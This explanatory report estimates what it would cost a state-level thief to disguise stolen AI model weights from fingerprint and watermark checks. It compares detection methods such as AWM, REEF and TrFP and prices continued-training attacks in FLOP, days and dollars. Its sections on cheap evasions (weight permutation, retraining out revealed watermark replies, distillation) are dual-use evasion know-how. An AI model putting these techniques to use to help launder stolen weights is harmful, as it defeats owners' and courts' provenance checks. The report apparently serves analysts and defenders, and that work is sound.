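# What it would cost a well-resourced thief to disguise stolen AI model weights from fingerprint checks

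## What a weight thief holds, what a fingerprint check looks for, and how training cost is counted

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by a long computation called training. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model, even if they could not have trained it. A developer whose weights were stolen may later find a suspiciously similar model under another name and want to prove where it came from. To do so, the developer looks for a feature of the original model that remains in the suspect model even after the thief has altered it.

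A thief who expects a fingerprint check has a reason to alter the weights before using them openly, until nothing links them to their owner, while keeping as much of the model's ability as possible. This is laundering, in roughly the sense the word has for money. It uses up chips, training text and time, and it can make the model worse. An analyst at a laboratory, a ministry or an insurer can roughly estimate how much of the stolen weights' value would remain after laundering, starting from an inventory of what the thief has.

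### What comes with the file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, describes a model's weights as the product of costly chips, data and improvements in training method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded. A thief pays none of that. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model, which are computing power and the architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word; three English words make about four tokens.) RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the way the weights are laid out, and adds that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because so many engineers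 need to know it. It is therefore safest to assume the thief has the architecture too.

The thief also gets the model's full probabilities, which a paying customer usually does not. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then one token is picked. Customers mostly see only the picked tokens. Someone with the weights can read every probability, for any prompt, as often as their chips allow, and nobody can suspend their account. In a joint advisory on the copying of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that six Chinese companies drew billions of tokens out of American models over millions of requests, using proxies and shared subscriptions to get around blocks. Those companies were copying from answers alone, which are a far poorer source than the full probabilities available to someone with the weights.

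The file does not contain the training data, most of the know-how needed to make the next model, or the training environments, which are the practice tasks and automatic graders that developers use to train a model further after its first round of training. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish stolen weights, which give "immediate, deployable capability" that the thief can run and fine-tune without doing any research, from stolen know-how, which gives the capacity to build models. They acknowledge that the distinction is not absolute, since weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

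The missing training data matters most for disguising the weights. RAND points out that developers often scrape training text from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so a thief can assemble a similar dataset. But the thief won't have the owner's selection of text, and retraining on a worse selection risks degrading the model's performance.

### Fingerprints, implanted marks and where to look for them

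A fingerprint is a feature that arises in ordinary training and identifies a model and its descendants. An implanted mark, also called a watermark, is a signal the owner adds on purpose. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues, calls both fingerprints, the first "intrinsic" and the second "invasive". Separate terms help when estimating costs because an implanted mark, unlike a fingerprint, works only if the owner added it before the theft.

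Checks also differ in what they need from the suspect. A weight-level check compares the numbers inside two models, so somebody has to hand over the suspect's weights. An output-level check needs only the suspect's answers to prompts. The survey has methods of all four resulting kinds, and simple versions look like this:

| | Weight-level check | Output-level check |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Compare a block of numbers in the suspect with the same block in the owner's model. Separate training runs normally start from different random numbers, so unrelated models have no reason to agree. | Put one fixed set of questions to both models and compare the pattern of answers, mistakes included. |
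| Implanted mark | Read off a short code that the owner hid across certain weights. | Send a secret, meaningless prompt and see whether the prearranged reply comes back. |

Xu and colleagues list five properties that a good fingerprinting method should have, and three of them directly affect the cost of laundering. Robustness means that the mark survives when someone fine-tunes the model, prunes it or merges it with another, and it determines how much a thief has to change. Reliability means that unrelated models do not match. Without it, a match proves little and the thief can deny everything. Stealthiness means that the mark is hard to find without inside knowledge. A thief facing secret implanted marks cannot be sure when they are all gone, and so may have to spend more than necessary.

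Text watermarks are different, despite the similar name. They are statistical patterns in a model's writing, used to trace that writing. Xu and colleagues explain that many of them come from software that runs alongside the model and nudges its choice of words. That software is not in the weights, so a thief who takes only the weights does not take those watermarks.

### Who the thief is

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, from OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions. Each category sets an upper limit on the resources available to a single operation.

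| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
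| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The sophisticated thief in the opening question belongs in the last two rows. According to the definitions, the top cyber powers conduct more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so operations at that level are not rare.

These budgets, though, cover only "the specific operation", meaning the break-in, and not what the thief does with the file afterwards. An OC4 budget of $10 million is about an eighth of the training cost that RAND cites for GPT-4. A thief with only that budget could steal a frontier model and then be unable to afford much retraining, but a thief in the same category whose government can use a national AI company's data centre would not face that limit. OC3 includes the disgruntled senior researcher, who has hardly any money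 but may already have access and could sell the file to someone with plenty of chips. The category measures how hard a thief is to keep out, so an analyst estimating what laundering would cost them also needs to know how many chips they control.

If the thieves already own those chips, the purchase price is the wrong measure too. RAND makes a similar point about hacking tools. Once a state has built them, one more attack costs far less than developing the capability did. The cost of using a chip for a month to disguise stolen weights is the value of the other work it would have done in that time.

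### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Two approximations cover nearly everything:

running a model (a "forward pass") ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

training a model ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameter count is the number of weights. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how every weight should change and takes about twice as much computation. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on sparse models, counts 2 operations per parameter to carry the error signal back through the layer and 2 more to compute the change to the weight itself. Together, the two passes take 6 operations per parameter per token.

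The rule is crude but fairly accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. It leaves out computation that grows with the length of each training text, so it would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

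Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks, called experts, and the other experts go unused. For these models, only the parameters active on each token should be counted. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that number by dividing the parameters in the experts by the sparsity factor (all experts over active experts), then adding the parameters that every token passes through. For example, a hypothetical model might have 1,000 billion parameters, with 960 billion in experts, one in sixteen of which is active, and 40 billion used by every token. Its active count is 960/16 + 40, or 100 billion. Using the full 1,000 billion would overstate every cost tenfold.

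Running one trillion tokens through this hypothetical model therefore takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and training it on that many tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Turning operations into days takes one more formula, which Erben and colleagues share with the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation therefore performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ per day. xAI had a cluster of that size in Memphis by July 2024.

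A sensible total to convert into days is 10²⁶ FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than that to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning done after the first stage of training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. On the cluster just described, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days at the middle utilisation rate, 59 days at 20% and 20 days at 60%. On 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, it takes 179 days at the middle rate.

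That total approximates the from-scratch cost, which is the compute needed to train an equally able model without using the stolen one. It is a natural benchmark for the compute needed to disguise stolen weights, because a thief who needs nearly as much has saved little by stealing. The total is probably somewhat low for a thief, since Anthropic's engineers used Anthropic's own methods and data, and an outsider might need much more compute to match their results.

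Training the invented model on a trillion tokens takes 0.6% of 10²⁶ operations, or about four hours on the large cluster. How much compute laundering takes therefore depends on how many trillions of tokens it needs, and on whether the thief can start from the stolen weights or has to start over with fresh ones.

These figures are all rough. Lower-precision arithmetic can double a chip's speed, which halves the number of days a job takes. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Erben and colleagues report that estimates of a training run based on the model and those based on the chips can differ by up to a factor of two when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs, and an outsider estimating a thief's plans will have to guess most of them. Running a model to produce new text is also slower than its FLOP count suggests, because chips spend time fetching weights from memory,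 which *Inference economics of language models* treats separately from the arithmetic.

Two of the Commission's accounting rules also work well for theft. A developer who generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of an older one need not count the compute used to train the older one. Likewise, a thief's cost includes every pass through the stolen model, even those whose results are discarded, but not the owner's cost of training it.

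### The four prices, and what makes a thief pay them

Besides compute, laundering requires data and calendar time, and it can leave the model unable to do some things it could do before. Any retraining needs a lot of decent text, which the thief has to find, buy or generate. Calendar time depends partly on compute, because more chips shorten a training run, but they do little to shorten the weeks spent preparing the data, testing the result and starting over when a run fails. Analysts are most likely to leave out the lost ability because it doesn't appear on an invoice, but it could well matter more than the other three to a thief who stole the model in order to be ahead.

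A thief can trade some of these four against others. For instance, more training may restore lost ability, but it uses compute and takes weeks. A single figure in dollars or FLOP can therefore mislead, and a useful estimate keeps the four separate until it is clear which one the thief is short of.

A thief has to pay these costs only if someone can check the model, and how much they can check depends on how the thief uses it. If the thief publishes the altered weights, both the weights and the model's answers can be checked. If the thief sells access over the internet, only the answers can be checked, unless a court or a regulator can demand the weights file. A thief who runs the model privately, in a data centre that no inspector enters, faces no check and can use the weights exactly as stolen.

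## Choosing the checks a disguised model would have to pass

Nobody can estimate the cost of disguising stolen weights without first naming the check they have to pass. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the internal order of the weights in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, in a way that left its answers the same. A check that compares two models' weights number by number then gave the original and the shuffled copy a similarity of 0.09 out of 1, while another check gave them 1.00. A thief could therefore pass the first check for almost nothing, without any retraining, but the same shuffle would not help against the second.

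The checks below are listed from easiest to hardest for a thief to pass. The order is approximate because each published comparison covers only some of them.

### Checks that need only the answers

Some output-level checks look for natural fingerprints, including two that *Stemma* (2026) compares with its own method. *Model Provenance Testing* gives both models the same openings and counts how often they continue with the same token. LLMPrint adds specially built endings to prompts so that a model has to favour one of two words, then compares the two models' preferences over many such pairs.

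Others look for implanted marks. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two. Instructional Fingerprinting sends eight prompts made of random characters and counts the mark as present if any of them returns the owner's key. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 ordinary questions with prearranged odd answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

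Natural fingerprints in a model's answers are often unreliable even when nobody has tried to disguise the model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared next-token probabilities and found that Code Llama, which Meta trained from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two models with no shared training. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two published output-level checks, Logits and QueRE, and found both false matches and missed matches. Logits gave Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B a similarity of 0.997, but gave Llama-2-7B and its real descendant Llemma only 0.84. QueRE gave a perfect 1.00 to the unrelated OPT-6.7B and 0.09 to a merged model made partly from Llama-2-7B.

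The operator of a service can also change its answers without changing the weights, for example by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation) or by using retrieval, where the service looks up documents before replying. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests its method on LeafBench, a collection of 149 models built from seven base models. LeafBench includes both kinds of change because they are so common in honest products.

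A thief who runs the stolen model as a service controls everything it sends back, and can therefore also alter the replies. Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that most earlier methods ignore this. They add that an owner who relies on an implanted mark to prove ownership in court has to reveal at least one secret prompt and its reply, and the thief can then train the model to stop giving that reply before the next case. In their tests, attacks of these kinds reduced the success rate of earlier methods to 0%.

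In the paper that introduced it, the iSeal fingerprint kept a 100% success rate on 12 models. iSeal keeps part of the secret outside the model, in an encoder that turns prompts into what looks like gibberish, and uses error correction so that a partly altered reply still counts. The check still requires the suspect service to give some usable answer.

Xiong and colleagues also object to natural fingerprints because anyone with access to a service can extract one and falsely claim to own the model. An analyst should therefore assume that a thief who only sells access can pass most current output-level checks cheaply, unless the owner implanted something like iSeal or a court can obtain the weights.

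### Rearrangements that cost almost nothing

An investigator who has the suspect's weights can compare the two files directly, but this can miss a copy because a model's internal numbering is arbitrary. Each token enters the model as a row of several thousand numbers from the embedding table, whose columns have no natural order. If someone reorders those columns and makes the matching change everywhere else, every calculation comes out the same, much as a spreadsheet gives the same totals after its columns move and its formulas are updated to match. Flipping signs or rescaling can work the same way, provided a later step cancels the change.

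These are function-preserving rearrangements. They need no training text and hardly any computing, and they don't make the model less capable, so a check that they defeat adds almost nothing to the cost of laundering. PCS, the number-by-number comparison in the opening example, is such a check.

Zhu and colleagues use the arbitrary order of hidden units, which compute a model's intermediate values, to test whether two models started from independent random numbers. If they did, the order of the units in one model is unrelated to the order in the other, and shuffling one model's units should make the pair look no less alike. The test compares the original order with many shuffles. If the original gives a closer match than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that unrelated models would produce this result once in a hundred tries.

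A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. It combines the results from all layers into one p-value. The researchers ran these tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and Code Llama, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to store.

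Unlike the others, this test gives exact p-values. Its false-alarm rate is proven under assumptions about how the owner's model was produced, but none about the suspect's. An owner who accuses only at a p-value of one in a million or less therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of accusing an innocent model. But the two models must have the same architecture, and if a thief reorders the stolen model's units, the test will miss the theft, though its false-alarm rate won't rise.

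*HuRef*, a 2024 method, withstands reordering by multiplying certain weight matrices together, so that a shuffle in one cancels the matching shuffle in the next. According to Xu and colleagues, it then converts the result into an image, so that an owner can publish a recognisable fingerprint without publishing the weights. Tang and colleagues found that HuRef's score stayed at 1.00 through every reordering they tried. But Zhu and colleagues report that a model can still evade it through other changes that preserve the model's outputs.

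*HuRef* is too optimistic in claiming that the direction of a model's weights, taken as one long list of numbers, hardly changes in later training, even continued pretraining. Its fingerprint check relies on that claim, but *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author, found that the check caught only five of ten models that had gone through long continued training, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

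### How AWM finds the original under the rearrangement

AWM begins with a question about the thief: which changes to the weights would leave the model's behaviour intact? Zeng and colleagues worked through the parts of a standard language model and found that each part rules out most of them. They concentrated on the query and key matrices, two blocks of weights in every layer that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. If W is one of these matrices in the owner's model, the matching one in a disguised copy must look like this:

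W′ = (1/c) · U · W · P · D + E

Here P reorders the columns, D flips some signs, c rescales everything, U is a rotation, and E stands for all other changes, which come from real training or restructuring. This formula is convenient for a cost estimate because c, U, P and D cost the thief almost nothing, and only E has a substantial cost. To evade a check that ignores those four changes, the thief would have to spend money on E.

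AWM does so in four steps:

1. It finds the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies and keeps only those rows of the two embedding tables. About 100 shared tokens are enough.
2. It measures how alike each column of one table is to each column of the other, ignoring size and sign, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The pairing reveals P, and the signs of the paired columns reveal D.
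3. It applies the same reordering and sign flips to the owner's query and key matrices, so that both models now use the same internal numbering.
4. It compares each of these matrices with its counterpart in the suspect and averages the scores over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first looks for the best pairing of layers.

The rotation and the rescaling are still there at step 4, and the similarity measure takes care of them. The measure is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It doesn't compare the numbers in two matrices directly. For each matrix X it builds a second table, K = XXᵀ, which records how every row of X relates to every other row, and it compares those tables:

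CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K_X, K_Y) / √(HSIC(K_X, K_X) × HSIC(K_Y, K_Y))

HSIC is a statistic that measures how far two tables vary together. Rotating X by U turns K into XUUᵀXᵀ, and since UUᵀ cancels out for any rotation, K stays the same. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is still 1. Rescaling X multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the scale cancels too.

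Zeng and colleagues tested this by reordering, sign-flipping, rescaling and rotating five open models. AWM scored every altered copy as 100% similar to its original.

Their main test used 150 pairs of models. Sixty were related, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, continued training, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning, and upcycling (expanding a model into a mixture of experts). The other 90 were all the possible pairs within two groups of unrelated models, ten with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion. Average similarity was 0.49% among the smaller models and 0.26% among the larger ones, and the highest score for any unrelated pair was 1.5%. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. One comparison takes under 30 seconds on a single Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card.

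This record is very good but short. Even if the 90 pairs were independent, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. They are not independent, because they were made from only 20 models, all of them small by current standards. The 60 related models came mostly from developers with no reason to hide which model they started from, so the test is better evidence about ordinary development than about a determined thief.

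### Two other weight-level checks that survive reordering

GhostSpec, developed by Wang and colleagues, multiplies pairs of attention matrices and records the singular values of each product, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Reordering and rotation leave these values unchanged. GhostSpec also matches layers between models of different depths, so it can compare a pruned model with its original.

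It reached an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 pairs, which combines the share of descendants caught with the share of accusations that were right. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best score on those same pairs, so performance on new models could well be worse. In a separate comparison, two independently trained models, Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, scored 0.78. A descendant of Llama-2-7B scored only 0.89 after heavy pruning, which leaves little room for a threshold between the two scores.

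Zhu and colleagues built a second test for suspect models whose units someone may have reordered. It uses two blocks of weights in each layer that the researchers believe a thief would have to reorder together to keep the model working. The test matches the suspect's units to the original's twice, once with each block, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the suspect is a copy, the matchings agree whatever the new order is.

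This version no longer gives exact p-values, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would. For every related pair, the results were close to zero, and they stayed there when the researchers retrained single layers from scratch.

Both tests by Zhu and colleagues define a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, because its weights started from their own random numbers. The tests therefore cannot detect a thief who distils the stolen model.

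### Checks that look at what happens inside

A model turns each prompt into a series of internal representations, one after each layer. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the same 200 or so prompts through both models and compares these representations, again with CKA. It is very hard for a descendant to evade this check. In the paper's tests, models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average similarity to it of 0.96, and unrelated models averaged 0.24.

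Later researchers got very different results for unrelated models. When Zeng and colleagues ran REEF on their 90 unrelated pairs, the averages were 42% and 47%, with many pairs above 80% and some above 95%. Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.73. One reason may be that REEF's makers tested it mainly with Llama-2-7B as the reference. When Wang and colleagues ran REEF, unrelated models scored about 0.25 against Llama-2-7B but 0.75 and 0.83 against Mistral-7B. If Llama 2's internals happen to be unusual, testing mainly against it would make REEF look better than it is.

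Tang and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The first is that the usual way of computing CKA overstates similarity when there are few prompts and many dimensions, as in REEF. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random noise scored 0.976. A known correction reduced the score to 0.001. AWM uses the corrected version, and Zeng and colleagues found that AWM separated related from unrelated models far less well without the correction.

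The second cause has no similar fix. After the correction, seven separately trained models still had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 with one another. When the researchers kept the architectures but replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46. So training makes models more alike inside, probably because they learn similar things from similar text. Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers count as unrelated, than to its own instruction-tuned version.

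Their alternative, TrFP, looks at how the representation changes from layer to layer. For each prompt and each layer it records three numbers:

- how large the layer's change is compared with the representation it started from
- how much that figure differs from the one for the previous layer
- how far the representation has now moved from where it began

All three depend only on lengths and distances, so reordering the dimensions doesn't change them. With a threshold of 0.5, TrFP correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. But the unrelated pairs come from only seven model families, so they cover just 21 distinct pairings of families.

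The owner can keep TrFP's prompts secret, which may affect the thief's costs. A thief has both models and can privately rerun a public check like AWM until the disguise passes, but can't be sure of passing a test with unknown prompts. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models specifically to lower their TrFP scores. The scores on the owner's secret prompts stayed above the threshold, and stronger attempts damaged the models. However, the fine-tuning was light, at 1,000 steps, and the researchers say that stronger attacks need more study.

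### Catching descendants without accusing innocents

REEF is the clearest example of why a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In tests by Tang and colleagues, with the threshold at 0.5, it flagged all 98 related pairs but also all 672 unrelated ones. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, with the threshold high enough to keep false alarms to 1%, it caught 18 of the 60 related pairs. At the same false-alarm rate, HuRef caught 52 and AWM caught all 60.

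A fixed threshold of 0.5 puts some methods at a disadvantage. AttnDiff, which compares patterns of attention, wrongly flagged 71% of unrelated pairs, but its scores averaged 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated ones, so a higher threshold would probably improve its results a good deal.

The false alarm rate an owner can tolerate depends on how many models are under suspicion. A rate of one percent may be acceptable when other evidence already points to a single suspect, but in a sweep of 10,000 published models it would produce about 100 wrong accusations. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another check based on singular values, lists chance matches in large registries among the problems that still need study. Running several checks on the same suspect also adds to the risk, since each could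 produce a false match. Guarantees like those Zhu and colleagues offer would help most here. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also aims to provide statistical guarantees, but no method yet seems to combine exact guarantees with resistance to a determined thief.

AWM is the most useful benchmark for estimating the cost of disguising stolen weights. Its results aren't affected by the free changes, its false-alarm record is good, and its developers published scores for models that had gone through long retraining, pruning and expansion. TrFP and the second test by Zhu and colleagues are worth adding because a thief can't know in advance which check an owner or a court will choose.

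| Check | Access to the suspect | What it compares | False-alarm record |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueRE and Logits | Outputs only | Answers or token probabilities | Scores of 1.00 and 0.997 for unrelated models (Wang and colleagues) |
| PCS | Weights | The numbers, position by position | None in 588 pairs at a threshold of 0.5 (Tang and colleagues) |
| First independence test | Weights, same architecture | Whether hidden units match in their original order | Exact rate, chosen in advance (Zhu and colleagues) |
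| HuRef | Weights | Products of matrices that cancel reordering | None in 672 pairs at 0.5 (Tang and colleagues) |
| GhostSpec | Weights | Singular values of attention products | 0.78 for one unrelated pair; threshold tuned on its own test pairs (Wang and colleagues) |
| Second independence test | Weights, and running the model | Whether two matchings of hidden units agree | Behaved like a p-value on 141 unrelated pairs (Zhu and colleagues) |
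| AWM | Weights | Query and key matrices, after undoing reordering | Highest unrelated score 1.5% in 90 pairs (Zeng and colleagues) |
| REEF | Internal representations | Representations of the same prompts | All 672 unrelated pairs flagged at 0.5 (Tang and colleagues) |
| TrFP | Internal representations | Changes from layer to layer | None in 672 pairs at 0.5 (Tang and colleagues) |

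## Pricing continued training of the stolen weights

Continued training is the simplest of the three routes. The thief keeps the model's structure and trains it further on new text, hoping that enough small changes to the weights will hide where they came from. Some implanted marks disappear after a few million tokens of extra training, but the best fingerprint checks can still link the model to the original after trillions.

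### How far long retraining moves a fingerprint

The best evidence concerns AWM, the check that undoes any rearrangement before comparing weights. Zeng and colleagues tested it on ten models, each made by training an open model on another 500 billion to 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code or mathematics. They report each result as the number of standard deviations above the average similarity of unrelated models.

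These numbers look enormous because unrelated models all score close to zero. Zeng and colleagues also give the similarity as a percentage for some fine-tuned models, which implies that one standard deviation is only about 0.28 percentage points. The last column below uses that figure to convert the AWM scores.

| Original and descendant | Extra tokens | HuRef (standard deviations) | AWM (standard deviations) | AWM similarity (approximate) |
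|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeGemma | 500 billion | 29.0 | 198 | 56% |
| Gemma-7B, CodeGemma | 500 billion | 39.5 | 269 | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B, Code Llama | 520 billion | 9.4 | 251 | 71% |
| Llama-2-70B, Code Llama | 520 billion | 3.4 | 241 | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B, Code Llama Python | 620 billion | 9.2 | 253 | 71% |
| Llama-2-70B, Code Llama Python | 620 billion | 2.8 | 233 | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B, Llemma | 700 billion | 8.2 | 250 | 71% |
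| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-Math | 700 billion | 1.0 | 183 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math | 1 trillion | 0.3 | 178 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5 trillion | 0.6 | 135 | 38% |

Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, had by far the most extra training. Its AWM score of 135 standard deviations was the lowest of the ten, but its similarity of 38% was still far above the 1.5% for the closest unrelated pair. HuRef's score for the same pair was only 0.57 standard deviations above average, which an unrelated model could easily reach by chance.

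Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Coder's extra training was therefore about 31% of the original amount, or more if Alibaba trained the 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 18 trillion.

Neither the number of extra tokens nor their share of the original training predicts the scores well. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so Llemma's extra 700 billion came to 35%. That is a slightly larger share than Coder's, yet Llemma's similarity to the original is 71%. Qwen2.5-Math had less than a fifth of Coder's extra training, and its similarity fell to 50%. How each developer trained presumably matters too. The ten results also aren't fully independent, because Llemma and the Python models all build on the same long runs of code training that produced Code Llama.

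Reinforcement learning hardly affects AWM. The ten models trained this way all scored about 355 standard deviations, a similarity of almost 100%. Changing a model's structure as well as training it can lower the score much further. Two models that developers had expanded into mixtures of experts scored 150 and 173, and Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from a larger model and retrained, scored only 12, a similarity of about 4%.

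Tang and colleagues tested six other checks on descendants of Llama-2-7B, and their results show roughly where HuRef fails. Its score was 0.999 after 1.8 billion tokens of extra training, 0.46 after 13 billion and about 0.02 after 500 billion. They count models that score below 0.5 as unrelated. The model with 13 billion extra tokens is a Chinese version whose developers also enlarged the vocabulary, which may explain part of the drop because HuRef uses the embedding table.

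PCS, the simple number-by-number comparison, was still 0.51 after 700 billion tokens of training, compared with an average of 0.03 for unrelated models. The training therefore hid the model from PCS less than a free shuffle of the weights does. TrFP, which tracks how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer, stayed above 0.999 for all six descendants.

### The same training on a frontier model

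Coder's continued training can be scaled to a frontier model by keeping either the number of tokens or the share of pretraining the same. Using the share requires the number of pretraining tokens, which developers rarely publish for their largest models. The second row of the table below therefore uses an assumed 40 trillion tokens for the invented model with 100 billion active parameters. The third row takes 31% of the 10²⁶ FLOP needed to train from scratch. That is probably too high, because the total includes reinforcement learning, but it serves as an upper figure.

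| Extra training | FLOP | Days on 100,000 H100s | Days on 16,384 H100s | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 6 | $5 million |
| 31% of 40 trillion tokens | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 13 | $10 million |
| 31% of 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 55 | $43 million |

The day counts assume 40% utilisation, and the $2 chip rental rate is an assumed round figure. A thief with access to a national AI company's data centre could carry out any of these training runs. A thief with only the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation could pay for the first row and perhaps the second.

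In the test by Tang and colleagues, HuRef could no longer link the model to the original after 13 billion tokens of continued training. The large cluster would take about three minutes to train on that many tokens, or about an hour if the number needed grows in proportion to the pretraining data. Evading HuRef would therefore add almost nothing to the thief's costs.

If the frontier model behaved like Coder, the thief could pay any price in the table and still be caught by AWM. A rough projection of the training needed assumes that each trillion tokens removes the same proportion of the remaining similarity. Coder fell from 100% to 38% in 5.5 trillion tokens, so it would reach 1.5%, the highest score for unrelated models, after about 24 trillion in total. That is 1.3 times as much text as Alibaba used to pretrain the original.

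The true number could be higher. Qwen2.5-Math lost half its similarity within a trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5-Coder lost only slightly more in 5.5 trillion, which suggests that the decline slows. If so, a thief relying on ordinary continued training would do better to pretrain a new model, which would share no weights with the stolen one.

### Retraining by someone who wants to hide

The developers of those ten models weren't trying to hide where their models came from. Alibaba even kept "Qwen2.5" in Coder's name. A developer who wants a better programming model has good reason to preserve what the original has learned, and stops training when the results are good enough. A thief might train quite differently. The sample is also biased, because researchers can only test descendants whose origin is known, and a successfully disguised model would not be among them.

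The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who retrained two models, Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to evade TrFP without knowing the owner's prompts. Similarity to the original quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the evader's own prompts, but stayed above the threshold on the owner's prompts.

Increasing the strength soon stopped helping the thief. Doubling it to the strongest setting barely lowered Falcon3-7B's score on the owner's prompts but made its performance much worse.

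This is good evidence that keeping the prompts secret helps, but weak evidence about what a rich thief could achieve. The run's 1,000 steps changed only a small set of added weights. Even if each step covered 100,000 tokens, a generous figure for fine-tuning on this scale, the total would be 100 million tokens, and Coder's extra training used 55,000 times as many. Both models are also small, and damage that ruins a small model might be easier to repair with more training in a large one.

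The test also raises a slight concern about AWM. TrFP held up only on prompts the evader didn't have, and AWM has no secret part, so retraining aimed at AWM might succeed far sooner than the 24-trillion-token projection suggests. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

None of the related work published in 2026 independently tests AWM or TrFP against a determined evader. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) comes closest. Its check multiplies pairs of weight matrices within each layer and removes the part that all trained models share. The check separated all 21 related pairs of small language models from all 24 unrelated pairs, and deliberately rearranging the weights did not change its scores.

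Some of the related models had received additional training equal to a third of the original amount, about the same share as Coder. But Thakur and Khoury used the same children's stories for both stages, so the additional training probably changed the weights little. The models also had only about 30 million parameters.

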